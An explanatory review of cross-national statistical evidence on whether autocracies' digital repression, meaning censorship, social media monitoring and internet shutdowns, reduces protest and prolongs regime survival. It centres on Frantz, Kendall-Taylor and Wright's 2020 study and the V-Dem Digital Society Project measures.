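# Does digital repression prolong autocratic rule? The cross-national statistical evidence

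## How digital repression and regime survival are measured

Digital repression is a government's use of the internet, social media or artificial intelligence to censor, watch or disconnect citizens for political control. Examples include blocking websites, deleting posts, monitoring what people write online and switching off the internet during protests. Autocracies, meaning governments that citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections, use it more than democracies do, and many analysts believe it helps them stay in power. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) tested that belief across more than 80 autocratic regimes. It found less protest under heavier digital repression, but no robust effect on whether regimes fell.

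China is the usual example for the claim that digital repression prolongs autocratic rule. The Communist Party runs the largest censorship system in the world and has governed since 1949. But it had already ruled for half a century before most Chinese people went online, and it also has a disciplined party organization, a large police force and decades of economic growth behind it. Researchers cannot separate these causes by studying a single case. Adding other long-lived, heavily censored autocracies does not help, because it still leaves out the regimes that censored heavily and fell. Tunisia's regime, for example, fell in 2011, although its average digital repression score from 2000 until then was the third highest of any autocracy that Frantz and colleagues studied, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan. The government of Belarus ranked near the bottom and was still in power when the data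 ended in 2017. A fair test therefore has to include regimes that repressed a lot and a little, and regimes that lasted and fell, and measure them all the same way.

### What counts as survival

Studies of autocratic survival use three outcomes. The narrowest is a leader losing office, which happens fairly often without a change of regime. In North Korea, for example, Kim Jong Un succeeded his father in 2011, but the regime that began in 1948 continued.

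Regime collapse is a larger event, in which the ruling group itself loses control of the state. It doesn't always lead to democracy. In Guinea, a 2008 coup ended one autocracy and began another.

A democratization episode is a sustained improvement in a country's democratic institutions. It can begin while the old rulers are still in office and stall before they lose power. Digital repression might affect democratization, regime survival or a ruler's hold on office without affecting the other two, so a result for one may not apply to the others. For example, a ruler who uses surveillance to watch rivals inside the government may protect his own position without making the regime any safer.

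Frantz and colleagues studied regime collapse using dates from the Autocratic Regimes Data Set, which records when each autocratic regime began and ended. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz published it in 2014. The original covers 1946 to 2010, and an update extends it to 2017. It omits very small countries, such as Brunei, and countries where the state has lost most of its territory in a civil war, such as Libya after Muammar Gaddafi. One country can have several regimes in succession. Kyrgyzstan, for example, had one from 1991 to 2005 and another from 2005 to 2010.

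The main text of the 2020 paper reports 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017. The statistical models in its appendix include only 35, because they need complete data for each case and do not count the US invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as collapses. Of those 35 regimes, 26 were followed by democracy and nine by a failed state or a new autocracy.

### The Digital Society Project

Digital repression is harder to record than the end of a regime, which is a public event, because governments often hide the repression or pass it off as a technical fault. Most cross-national studies of it therefore need expert judgment. Frantz and colleagues took theirs from the Digital Society Project, a yearly survey set up in 2018 within Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a large research program that asks scholars around the world to rate political institutions. Facebook paid for the initial data collection, according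 to the Digital Society Project's *The Project*.

The survey's 35 indicators cover censorship, disinformation, internet regulation, online media and the use of social media to organize politically. Scores now cover roughly 180 countries and every year from 2000 to 2025. *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical expert as a scholar or professional with deep knowledge of a country, who is usually also a citizen or resident of it. Five or more experts normally answer each question about each country. Where only three or fewer answered, Mechkova and colleagues strongly advise against using the score.

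Experts answer the questions by judgment rather than by counting events. For example, they answer "How often does the government shut down domestic access to the Internet?" on a five-point scale from 0 ("extremely often") to 4 ("never, or almost never"). They also judge how comprehensively the government monitors political content on social media, from virtually all of it to none, and how many people use social media platforms that the government or its agents wholly control.

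Experts who see the same facts can choose different answers, because some are stricter than others about what "often" means. V-Dem therefore combines their answers with a Bayesian item response model, which estimates the level of repression in each country and year together with each expert's strictness and reliability. A simple average would confuse differences in strictness with differences in repression. To put countries on a common scale, V-Dem has some experts rate more than one country and has experts rate the same hypothetical cases. The published score is the median of the model's range of likely values for each country and year, and zero is roughly the average for all countries and years.

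The Digital Society Project (2019) released its first dataset in April 2019, so experts rated the years 2000 to 2017, which Frantz and colleagues used, largely in hindsight. The experts already knew which regimes had fallen, and that knowledge may have affected how repressive they remembered each regime to be.

### From six indicators to one index

Frantz and colleagues built their digital repression index from six of the 35 indicators, all of which concern what governments do in practice.

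| Indicator | What the experts rate | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|
| Internet shutdown | How often the government cuts domestic access to the internet | 0.919 |
| Social media monitoring | How much political content on social media the government watches | 0.910 |
| Social media censorship | How far the government deletes or filters political posts | 0.908 |
| Internet filtering | How often the government blocks websites to censor political information | 0.898 |
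| Social media shutdown | How often the government cuts access to social media platforms | 0.855 |
| State-run alternatives | How widely people use platforms that the government controls | 0.806 |

The index combines V-Dem's scores for the six indicators, each rescaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, into a single number for each country and year. A higher number means more repression, the reverse of the survey's scale. The average autocracy scores 0.79 and the average democracy −0.51.

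To check that the six belong together, they calculated Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability. For k rescaled items whose average correlation with one another is r, the formula is:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Alpha is zero when the items are unrelated and approaches one when they rise and fall together. The index has a very high alpha of 0.943, which for six items implies an average correlation of about 0.73 between any two of them. Countries with a bad score on one item therefore tend to have bad scores on the others. This doesn't establish that the items measure digital repression, because experts who answered every question from one general impression of a country would also produce a high alpha.

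The paper's second index measures digital capacity and has four items on the state's technical ability: cyber security, internet shutdowns, filtering and regulation of online content. The filtering and shutdown items measure the state's ability "independent of whether it actually does so in practice". The index's alpha is 0.818, lower than that of the repression index. The two indices correlate at only 0.42, so they capture different things. Eritrea and Tajikistan, for example, repress more than their capacity would suggest, because crude methods such as internet shutdowns take little skill. Feldstein's *Digital Repression Index 2010-19* (2020) separates repression from capacity in the same way.

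The repression index omits some of the practices that worry analysts most. The survey has no questions on AI surveillance, such as facial recognition or the automated analysis of personal data. It does have questions on how often governments spread false information on social media and on arrests for political content online, but Frantz and colleagues left those answers out of the index. Their results therefore concern censorship, social media monitoring and shutdowns, even though the paper's definition of digital repression also includes AI and disinformation.

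### How well the index matches other records

Frantz and colleagues compared the index with three records that other researchers compiled independently. A good measure should broadly agree with these records, but the correlations were weak. The index correlates at 0.20 with Jan Rydzak's count of internet shutdowns, at 0.25 with another count by Philip Howard and colleagues, and at 0.17 with the OpenNet Initiative's tests of which websites governments blocked. V-Dem's single item on internet shutdowns correlates about as weakly with the same three records, at 0.15, 0.27 and 0.16 respectively.

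Their explanation is that the event counts include many local shutdowns, such as those in Kashmir in India, while V-Dem's experts rate the country as a whole and probably think first of the capital and the main cities. Those are also the places where protest most threatens a government. This explanation is reasonable for shutdowns, and the two outside counts correlate at only 0.24 with each other, so neither can serve as a firm standard. It is less convincing for the OpenNet Initiative scores, which measure the filtering of political websites rather than local shutdowns, though those scores cover only selected countries.

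Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler (2023), in *Is remote measurement a better assessment of internet censorship than expert analysis?*, used 325 country-years between 2016 and 2020 to check independently whether V-Dem, the US organization Freedom House, and the digital rights group Access Now agreed that a government had shut down the internet. Access Now confirms each shutdown individually. All three sources agreed in 64% of cases. V-Dem alone reported a shutdown in 19%, and Access Now alone in about 1%.

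Some of V-Dem's extra shutdowns look like errors. V-Dem's data record a shutdown in Venezuela in 2019, when the government blocked social media but did not turn off the internet. The scores also imply that shutdowns were almost as common in 2000 as they were two decades later, although other research describes them as very rare before 2011. Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler suspect that some experts rate a country's general level of freedom instead of the specific act in the question, which would explain why the six items correlate so closely. This is a serious concern for research on survival, because if the index partly reflects a general lack of freedom, any link between it and long-lived regimes could be due to repression of every kind, both online and offline.

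But the event records also have gaps, often in the countries a study of autocracies needs to cover. Access Now missed 30 shutdowns that both V-Dem and Freedom House reported, and 20 of those were in North Africa, the Middle East or Central Asia, where journalists and volunteers often cannot safely confirm what happened. A low correlation with event counts is therefore partly due to the counts missing censorship in closed countries.

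Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) are more favorable in the project's own validation article, *Measuring online political activity*, where they report that the data align with existing datasets on internet freedom. They found the largest gap with Freedom on the Net, Freedom House's yearly scoring of selected countries, in Ethiopia, and examined that case in depth. Agreement with Freedom on the Net is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with recorded events would be, because Freedom House also relies on expert judgment and some of the same people may contribute to both.

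The index can probably distinguish very repressive governments from mild ones, but a small rise or fall from one year to the next is much less certain to reflect a real change in what a government did.

### Estimating the risk of collapse

To connect the scores with survival, researchers arrange the data so that each row is one regime in one year. The outcome is 1 if the regime collapsed that year and 0 if it did not. Frantz and colleagues had 929 such rows and 35 collapses, which gives a baseline risk of just under 4% a year. The model then estimates how that risk varies with repression. In simplified form:

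Pr(regime i collapses in year t) = F(a + b·D + c·X + g)

Here D is the regime's digital repression score, X stands for other features of the country, g allows the risk to change as a regime ages, and F turns the total into a probability. A negative b means that regimes that use more digital repression fall less often. Frantz and colleagues estimated models of this type and also used kernel least squares, which does not assume a fixed shape for the relationship.

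The meaning of b depends on which regimes the model compares. A pooled comparison uses differences between regimes as well as changes over time, so it tests whether governments that repress more, such as North Korea's, fall less often than governments that repress less, such as Mozambique's. A third factor may confound this comparison by affecting both repression and survival. For example, a well-organized state can filter the internet, pay its soldiers and police its streets. If such states last longer, their censorship will look effective even if it contributes nothing. To reduce this problem, Frantz and colleagues adjusted for digital capacity, citizens' online activity, income per person, and whether a military officer or an established party led the regime. They could not adjust for factors that nobody has measured well, such as the loyalty of the army.

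A within-regime comparison deals with part of this problem by testing whether a government, such as Ethiopia's, was safer in years when it repressed more than it usually did. One way to do this is to add each regime's average score to the model, so that b reflects only departures from that average. This removes the influence of any trait that stays the same throughout a regime's life, even if nobody has measured it, but not the influence of traits that change, such as growing public anger. Another drawback is that only 18.5% of the variation in the index occurs within regimes. The comparison discards the rest, which consists of lasting differences between them.

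Experts give each country one rating for a whole calendar year, so the rating can reflect the effects of a regime's collapse that year. Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, fled in January 2011, and the country's digital repression score for 2011 dropped sharply because his regime had fallen. Matching the 2011 score with the 2011 collapse would make it look as if a mildly repressive government had lost power, and would treat a result of the collapse as a cause. Frantz and colleagues therefore lagged the score by one year, which pairs Tunisia's high 2010 score with the 2011 collapse. The lag does not rule out reverse causation altogether, since a government that sees trouble coming may tighten its controls a year or more before it falls.

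## The case that digital repression keeps autocrats in power

The best-known version of this view is *The Digital Dictators* (2020), an essay in the magazine Foreign Affairs by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, the same researchers whose working paper found no robust effect on regime collapse. They wrote that "digital autocracies have grown far more durable than their pre-tech predecessors", and reported that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, but for almost 25 years since then. They also reported that, of the 91 regimes that had lasted more than a year, the 37 that collapsed between 2000 and 2017 had significantly lower digital repression scores, on average, than the 54 that survived.

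The change in duration is weak evidence about the effect of technology. The data end in 2017, so a regime that had ruled for 25 years by then took power by the early 1990s, before there was social media to censor. Cuba's regime dates from 1959 and Saudi Arabia's from 1927. Whatever kept such regimes in power before 2000 may have continued to do so afterward.

The gap between surviving and fallen regimes is more relevant, because it compares heavy users of digital repression with lighter users over the same years. But Frantz and colleagues point out in the working paper that the survivors also had more digital capacity, which may confound the comparison. The case therefore depends on whether digital repression weakens the forces that bring regimes down.

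### Why it might work

Protest has become a greater danger to autocrats. Of the 198 autocracies that fell between 1946 and 2000, about a third ended in coups and about 16% in protests. Of the 44 that have fallen since 2000, coups ended about 9% and protests ended ten, or 23%. Another 19 lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protests. A government that can prevent mass protests has therefore dealt with one of the main threats to its rule.

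Digital tools make it cheaper to find the people who might organize those crowds. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 regular employees in 1989 and at least 500,000 informants, in a country of about 16 million. Few dictatorships could build anything similar. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had one security agent or informant for every 5,090 citizens, and Chad under Hissène Habré had one for every 10,000. A government can now buy surveillance software and train a small group of officials to use it, often with foreign help. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues add that people change their behavior when they assume the state is watching, so the state doesn't have to arrest them.

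Better information also allows more selective arrests. In Egypt, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government put software on dissidents' phones to read their email, follow their movements and see whom they had contacted. By 2019 it had arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result, according to reports that Frantz and colleagues cite. Arresting a few organizers is less likely to provoke a backlash than beating or detaining people at random, which can turn bystanders into opponents.

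Censorship and shutdowns make it harder for people to coordinate protests. Most people will join a protest only if they expect many others to come, and they need to know when and where to go. A government can delete the announcement, block the platform or, as Iran's did in November 2019, cut off the internet across the country once protests have begun.

Some of the same tools help rulers watch their own officials. China's censors often leave up complaints about local corruption on the social media site Weibo, and these complaints show the leadership which officials are performing badly.

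### A model of preventive repression

These arguments leave out that phones and social media also help the opposition organize, and it isn't obvious whether they help the government or the opposition more. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu 2020) uses game theory to model what happens when technology helps both sides. It focuses on preventive repression, which is anything a government does to keep opponents from organizing, such as surveillance and censorship.

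The model has two players, a government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort, r, to put into prevention, and the opposition chooses how much effort, p, to put into organizing. They choose at the same time. S(r) is the chance that the government stops the opposition before it can act. If prevention fails, G(p) is the chance that the opposition brings the government down. So:

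Pr(government falls) = (1 − S(r)) × G(p)

More effort raises each side's chance of success, but each extra unit of effort takes more resources than the last. Better technology, t, reduces the resources both sides need for an extra unit of effort.

A government that expects more organizing represses more, because it has more to prevent, but an opposition that expects more repression organizes less, because its efforts will probably fail. Governments therefore repress more when organizing becomes easier, and easier repression discourages organizing.

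Dragu and Lupu illustrate this with a simple case in which S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and the costs are r²/2t for the government and p²/2t for the opposition. The government then does best by choosing r = tp, and the opposition by choosing p = t(1 − r). Solving the two equations together gives:

r = t² / (1 + t²)

p = t / (1 + t²)

Pr(government falls) = t / (1 + t²)²

Putting numbers into these formulas shows the pattern. The values of t have no real-world units.

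| Technology (t) | Preventive repression (r) | Opposition effort (p) | Chance the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3% |

Preventive repression rises all the way down the table, and so does the government's chance of stopping the opposition early. Dragu and Lupu prove that both results hold in general, not only in this example. The chance that the government falls, however, rises only at first, when better technology makes organizing easier but prevention is still weak. Past a turning point, about 0.58 in this example, further advances reduce that chance.

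A government that can choose which technologies to let in does better than one that cannot. If an advance makes only repression easier, as facial recognition might, the government's risk of falling always declines. Dragu and Lupu suggest that China and Russia, which have considerable control over technology at home, may be close to this situation. If an advance makes only organizing easier, the government is worse off and would rather block it.

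The model gives a coherent reason to expect digital repression to prolong autocratic rule, but only for governments that are past the turning point or can keep out tools that mainly help their opponents. It does not show which real governments meet either condition. In the model, repression works mainly by preventing protest movements from forming, so studying only the movements that did form will understate its effect.

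### Fewer protests

The strongest statistical evidence for this view concerns protest. Frantz and colleagues combined their digital repression index with the Mass Mobilization Project, a dataset of antigovernment protests with 50 or more participants. Their data covered 960 regime-years from 88 regimes in 75 countries between 2001 and 2017. More than 550 of those regime-years (58%) had at least one protest, so an effect on protest is much easier to detect than an effect on regime collapse, which happened 35 times.

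Their main estimate compares each regime with itself over time. A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than one standard deviation, goes with a 4 to 6 percentage point lower chance of protest the following year. For an average regime, the chance would be about 53% instead of 58%. The estimate adjusts for digital capacity, use of online media, population, the age of the regime, the time since the last protest and the general rise in protest over the period.

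They repeated the test with other statistical methods, and with the number of protests instead of whether any occurred. Every estimate in the table is negative, meaning less protest under heavier digital repression, but not all are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Outcome | Method | Comparison | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any protest | Kernel least squares | Within-regime | Yes |
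| Any protest | Linear model with regime and year effects | Within-regime | Yes |
| Any protest | Correlated random effects probit | Within-regime | Narrowly not (p = 0.053) |
| Any protest | Conditional logit | Within-regime | No (p = 0.080) |
| Any protest | Ordinary logit and linear models | Pooled | Yes |
| Number of protests | Kernel least squares | Within-regime | Yes |
| Number of protests | Correlated random effects negative binomial | Within-regime | No |

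The two results that narrowly miss significance matter little, since a p-value of 0.053 is hardly different from one of 0.049. The within-regime negative binomial model, a standard method for counts, is a more serious exception. Its standard error is about as large as its estimate, so the data are compatible with no effect on the number of protests. A second negative binomial model gives a significant result, but it doesn't isolate changes within regimes.

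The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The estimated drop for each unit of repression is about 35 percentage points in the linear model with regime and year effects, seven times the main estimate, and 13 points in the pooled linear model. Frantz and colleagues added 20 other possible explanations to the first of these models, one at a time, and the result remained statistically significant with all but two, trade and judicial independence.

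The link between digital repression and whether any protest occurred was strongest in the 2000s and then weakened, while the link with the number of protests grew stronger. Governments may have become better at containing protest movements than at preventing them, which would not quite fit Dragu and Lupu's model.

Frantz and colleagues use Cambodia as their example. Prime Minister Hun Sen, in office since 1985, had largely kept the opposition out of the traditional media before the election of July 2013, so the opposition campaigned online. The election was fraudulent, and thousands of people demanded a new one. Garment workers and tuk-tuk drivers later joined them. The government used force against the protesters and also tightened its control of the internet. One provider temporarily blocked Facebook in August 2013, and in December the authorities in Siem Reap province closed more than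 40 internet cafés. In late 2014 the government set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor antigovernment activity online, and in late 2015 a new law gave it broad power over telecommunications companies. Cambodia had 36 protests in 2014 and one in 2017.

This sequence fits the argument, but the movement had begun to fade by July 2014, before the government set up the Cyber War Team or passed the telecommunications law. Those measures may have helped to stop protest from returning, but they can't explain why it first declined. The violence against protesters explains that decline at least as well as a temporary block on Facebook does.

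### More violence, not less

Digital repression could be a substitute for high-intensity repression, meaning torture and political killings, because a government that can prevent protest online might need less violence. It could also be a complement, because police can use surveillance to identify whom to go after. This makes violence more precise and less likely to cause a backlash, so the government uses more of it.

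Frantz and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. They compared yearly changes in digital repression with yearly changes in V-Dem's index of physical violence by the state, which removes fixed differences between regimes. Violence rose when digital repression rose. This held after they adjusted for digital capacity and online activity, and when they left out years of civil war or regime collapse.

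Across 883 regime-years from 77 regimes, a rise in digital repression predicted a rise in violence a year later. The estimate for violence predicting later digital repression was also positive, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This is some evidence that digital repression leads to violence, though a government planning a crackdown might well increase its monitoring first and make the arrests later.

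V-Dem's experts supply both scores, so a general impression that a country was getting worse could lead them to raise both. Frantz and colleagues partly addressed this concern by repeating the test with measures of violence drawn from US State Department and Amnesty International reports. The results were again positive and significant, but their size varied widely.

Research on Syria supports the idea that surveillance changes whom a government attacks. According to Frantz and colleagues' summary, Anita Gohdes found that internet surveillance by the Syrian government increased targeted violence against the opposition, and that the government used more indiscriminate violence where surveillance was impossible. Her finding, from one country at war, fits the cross-national evidence, but the cross-national scores measure how much torture and killing there was, not whether the victims were the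 people the government most feared. The claim that digital repression makes violence more precise therefore depends on cases such as Syria and Egypt.

In *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, a later summary of their research, Dragu and Lupu suggest instead that violent abuses may have declined around the world partly because governments now stop mass protests from forming, and so have fewer to put down by force. They point to China, which has had no recent massacre of protesters on the scale of Tiananmen Square in 1989. Both accounts could be right over different periods, if arrests and torture surge at first and governments need less violence once the opposition is broken. Frantz and colleagues thought a lasting increase in violence implausible for this reason, but their long-run estimates were also positive.

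Either pattern would help a ruler stay in power. The complement finding means that digital repression could protect a government through the arrests and killings it makes possible, even if censorship alone achieved little.

### Online disinformation and survival

Two further studies report that autocrats who spread more false information online are harder to remove from power. Disinformation differs from censorship and surveillance because it adds falsehoods to what people read instead of removing information or monitoring readers, and a government can spread a lot of it without blocking any websites. These results therefore support the broader claim that digital control helps autocrats stay in power, but not the specific claim that censorship, monitoring and shutdowns do.

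Sato and Wiebrecht (2024), in *Disinformation and Regime Survival*, studied 148 countries between 2000 and 2022. Their measure of disinformation is the Digital Society Project's question on how often a government spreads false information to influence its own people. For autocracies, the outcome is the start of a democratization episode, which has to add at least 0.10 to a country's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index. They adjusted for:

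- income per person and economic growth
- population and the share of people online
- the government's capacity to filter the internet
- political indoctrination in schools
- the level of democracy in the region and the country's own past experience of democracy

The predicted chance that a democratization episode begins in a given year falls from 10% in autocracies with the least disinformation to zero in those with the most. These are the two extremes, so a typical change in one country would have a much smaller effect. The result held when Sato and Wiebrecht compared countries only with themselves over time, when they used disinformation scores from up to four years earlier, and when they left out Russia, China and the United States. It also largely held after they adjusted for government control of social media, which suggests that it does not merely reflect censorship.

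They were also concerned that internet access might drive both disinformation and democratization, so they used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. To predict how many people are online today, their instrument combined each country's communication technology in the year 1500 with the worldwide growth of internet use. They still found an effect of disinformation. But the instrument is for internet access, not for disinformation, so it doesn't rule out reverse causation, in which a government already preparing to liberalize spreads fewer lies.

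The evidence on how disinformation works is thinner. Sato and Wiebrecht expected it to discourage protest by shifting blame away from the ruler and signaling that the state is strong. In autocracies, they found only that disinformation did not increase mobilization for democracy, which is weaker evidence than a decrease would be. Disinformation was associated with more rallies in support of autocracy, but that association disappeared in the instrumental variable test.

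Fewer democratization episodes need not mean fewer regime collapses. Sato and Wiebrecht found fewer completed transitions to democracy where disinformation was heavier. Completed transitions are a closer measure of regime collapse, but they exclude regimes that were replaced by new autocracies.

In *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, Yoo and Moon (2025) used panel data to study how long individual leaders survived in 81 autocracies between 2000 and 2014. They start from the fact that insiders rather than crowds remove most dictators. Online disinformation could help leaders against insiders too, by justifying a purge to the public, discouraging rivals from gathering support and silencing those who might speak out. Leaders whose governments used more digital disinformation were more likely to stay in office. This extends the argument to a threat that studies of protest do not cover, though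 the result is about leaders staying in office, not regime collapse.

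## The case that no effect on regime survival has been shown

A regime that faces less protest does not necessarily last longer, and studies of leaders or democratization episodes leave out many of the ways a regime can end. Frantz and colleagues test most directly whether digital repression prevents collapse in the last part of their 2020 working paper. They conclude in its appendix that the results "offer little support" for the idea that digital repression stabilizes autocracies.

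### Five estimates of the same effect

The models cover 929 regime-years from 82 regimes in 70 countries. These include 35 collapses, so the baseline risk of collapse is about 3.8% a year. Frantz and colleagues used five methods to estimate how this risk changes when the digital repression index rises by one unit. All five adjust for digital capacity, trends over time and other factors.

| Method | Comparison | Estimate | Standard error | Scale |
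|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | Pooled | −0.169 | 0.159 | Probit coefficient |
| Random-effects probit | Pooled | −0.214 | 0.238 | Probit coefficient |
| Correlated random-effects probit | Within-regime | +0.769 | 0.815 | Probit coefficient |
| Kernel least squares | Pooled | −0.0124 | 0.006 | Change in probability |
| Kernel least squares | Within-regime | −0.0038 | 0.004 | Change in probability |

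Negative estimates mean fewer collapses. An estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least about twice the size of its standard error. The pooled kernel estimate barely meets this threshold, and the others do not.

The probit estimates look far larger than the kernel estimates because they are on a different scale. A kernel estimate is a change in probability, so −0.0124 means that the yearly risk of collapse is 1.24 percentage points lower. A probit coefficient is a shift along a bell curve, which the model converts into a probability. The resulting change depends on the regime's starting risk. For a regime at the baseline risk of 3.8%, a shift of −0.169 lowers the risk to about 2.6%. The ordinary probit and the pooled kernel model therefore both give an association of about 1.2 points, but the probit estimate is much less precise.

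The correlated random-effects probit gives the opposite result. Taken literally, its estimate implies that digital repression raises the yearly risk of regime collapse from 3.8% to about 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 72%. This isn't good evidence that digital repression brings regimes down. Frantz and colleagues think the model overfits the data, meaning it has too many terms for so few collapses and picks up chance patterns.

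### How large the effect could be

If the pooled kernel estimate were causal, one more unit of digital repression would cut a regime's yearly risk of losing power from 3.77% to about 2.53% and raise its chance of lasting ten years from about 68% to 77%. These figures are calculations from the published table and assume that a regime's risk stays the same every year. Frantz and colleagues describe the association as "relatively small" in their abstract, but a ruler would probably care a great deal about cutting the risk by a third.

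The within-regime kernel estimate is a drop of only 0.38 points, with a rough 95% interval from −1.2 to +0.4 points. That interval corresponds to ten-year survival of about 77% to 65%, compared with 68% at the baseline risk. Because the interval includes both a benefit almost as large as the pooled estimate and a small harm, these data cannot settle whether digital repression protects regimes.

### Why the test is weak

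Most of the information in a survival model comes from the collapses, and there were only 35. If a one-unit increase in digital repression really did cut the risk of collapse by about a third, a study with a standard error as large as the ordinary probit's would find a statistically significant effect less than one time in five. For the study to have an 80% chance of finding one, the increase would have to cut the yearly risk from 3.8% to about 1.3%.

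The within-regime comparison uses even less information. If the 18.5% of the index's variation that occurs within regimes is a share of the variance, a regime's score typically differs from its own average by about 0.35 units. The one-unit rise in the table is therefore almost three times a typical change. For a typical change, the kernel estimate implies a drop in risk of about 0.13 points, which is far too small to detect with 35 collapses. Random errors in the expert ratings, which distort small yearly changes most, also tend to push the estimate toward zero.

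A regime can also collapse only once. The 47 regimes in the sample that did not collapse contribute little to a within-regime test, because they have no collapse year to compare with their ordinary years.

The sample is large enough to detect some effects, however. In both kernel models, regimes with an established supporting party had a yearly risk more than three points lower than regimes without one, a statistically significant difference in each. Regimes led by a high-ranking officer had a significantly higher risk. An effect of digital repression as large as the one estimated for a supporting party would probably have shown up in these data.

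Digital repression could also protect a regime by reducing protests but endanger it by increasing state violence, and a test of regime collapse measures only the net effect. When Frantz and colleagues added state violence to the random-effects probit, the estimate for digital repression became slightly stronger, though still not statistically significant. They suggest that violence often backfires and makes collapse more likely. Their other results suggest that digital repression leads to more violence, so the backlash might cancel some of the benefit of fewer protests.

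They also looked separately at the 26 collapses that led to democracy. Ordinary, random-effects and correlated random-effects probits all gave negative estimates, which they regard as some support for the idea that digital repression stabilizes autocracies. None of the estimates was statistically significant, and their agreement adds little evidence because all three models use the same 26 events.

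### Why survivors and fallen regimes are hard to compare

The Foreign Affairs essay relied on the gap in average digital repression scores between regimes that survived and regimes that fell. But the survivors also had greater digital capacity, which predicts survival more consistently than repression does. Higher capacity is associated with a lower risk of collapse in all five models, and the estimate is statistically significant in three, compared with one for repression. In the pooled kernel model, a one-unit increase in capacity is associated with a 2.0-point lower risk, compared with 1.2 points for repression.

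Capacity may predict survival because it reflects the general competence of the state. But the capacity index also partly measures how well a government could filter or shut down the internet, whereas the repression index measures only how much it does so. Capacity might therefore predict survival because digital repression works only when it is done skillfully. In that case, adjusting for capacity would remove part of the effect of repression itself. Frantz and colleagues do not report a test of whether repression protects high-capacity regimes more than others, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

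Another problem with simply comparing surviving regimes with fallen ones is that the comparison, unlike the models, does not adjust for a regime's age. Of the 20 regimes with the highest average digital repression scores, 18 took power before 2000.

The averages also cover different years. A regime that fell in 2003 has scores only for the first few years of the century, when there was little social media to censor, while a survivor's average runs to 2017. Of the ten regimes with the lowest average scores, eight fell, seven of them by 2005. Digital repression rose in autocracies over the period, so survivors would tend to have higher averages even if repression had no effect. But the rise was modest, so it probably explains only a small part of the gap.

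As Dragu and Lupu point out, governments repress more when they expect more opposition, so even a perfect adjustment for capacity, age and timing would not remove reverse causation.

### Inconsistencies in the paper

Frantz and colleagues mark their most favorable result, the pooled kernel estimate, as statistically significant at the 5% level in an appendix table, but describe it as "not statistically significant" in the accompanying text. The published figures are too rounded to show which is right. The standard error is given as 0.006, so it could be anything from 0.0055 to 0.0065. The estimate is therefore between 1.9 and 2.3 times its standard error, and the threshold for significance is 1.96.

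The main text treats this estimate as evidence that digital repression lowers the risk of collapse. A footnote advises caution because probit and linear probability models of the same pooled comparison gave no significant result. That advice seems right whichever version is correct, because a result that narrowly reaches significance under only one of several methods depends too much on the choice of method.

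The main text counts 41 collapses and the models include only 35, but this difference matters less because the baseline risk is almost the same either way. At the main text's risk of 3.8% a year, 41 collapses imply about 1,080 regime-years, roughly 150 more than the models use.

### Whether more data would settle the question

Frantz and colleagues mistakenly argue that doubling the sample would roughly halve the standard error of the ordinary probit and make its estimate significant, provided the patterns in the data stayed the same. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes about four times as much data.

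| Size of sample | Standard error | Estimate ÷ standard error | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.159 | −1.06 | No |
| Twice as large | 0.113 | −1.50 | No |
| 3.4 times as large | 0.086 | −1.96 | Just |
| Four times as large | 0.080 | −2.13 | Yes |

The ordinary probit would need a sample about 3.4 times as large, with roughly 120 collapses. If regimes kept collapsing at the same rate, the data would have to run until the late 2050s. The claim about doubling does hold for the pooled kernel estimate, which is already borderline.

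They also suggest that many of the pooled estimates would be significant if the data ran from 1990 to 2020. That would less than double the number of years, so the ordinary probit estimate would still not be significant. It would also add a decade when most autocracies had hardly any internet to repress.

A larger sample would make the pooled estimate more precise but no less biased. Even with a hundred years of data, researchers could not tell how long well-organized states would have lasted without censorship. To estimate that, they need regimes whose digital repression changed for reasons unrelated to their stability, or better measures of everything else that keeps a regime in power.

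### Later research

No later study appears to have repeated the regime-collapse test with data covering more years, although the repression scores needed to do so exist. The Carnegie Endowment's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* combines eight items from the Digital Society Project, five of which are also in the index that Frantz and colleagues built. With the other three, a new test could include practices that the 2020 paper left out, namely arrests for political content online and false information spread by governments and by political parties. Researchers would also need dates for the regimes that have ended since 2017.

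The evidence from those endings is mixed. Omar al-Bashir lost power in Sudan in 2019, as did Sheikh Hasina in Bangladesh and Bashar al-Assad in Syria in 2024. Their regimes were among the 20 with the highest average digital repression scores up to 2017. But Armenia's government, which had one of the lowest scores, fell to mass protests in 2018. A new test would have to count every such case. Even with data through 2025, it would have only about a one-in-four chance of producing a statistically significant result if the true effect were the size that the ordinary probit suggests.

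Other recent cross-national studies use similar data or methods to answer different questions. Sato and Wiebrecht have data up to 2022, but they studied disinformation and democratization episodes. Su (2025), in *When Do Nondemocracies Legalize Online Information Control?*, used survival analysis, which models the time until an event, to explain why some nondemocratic governments adopt restrictive internet laws. The event in that study was a new law rather than the end of a regime.

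The preprint *Digital Authoritarianism* uses Digital Society Project data to compare methods across regime types. It reports that democracies have more capacity for digital repression than autocracies but generally hold back from using it. Frantz and colleagues found that autocracies have slightly more capacity. This disagreement matters because capacity is the main rival explanation for why heavily repressive regimes last.

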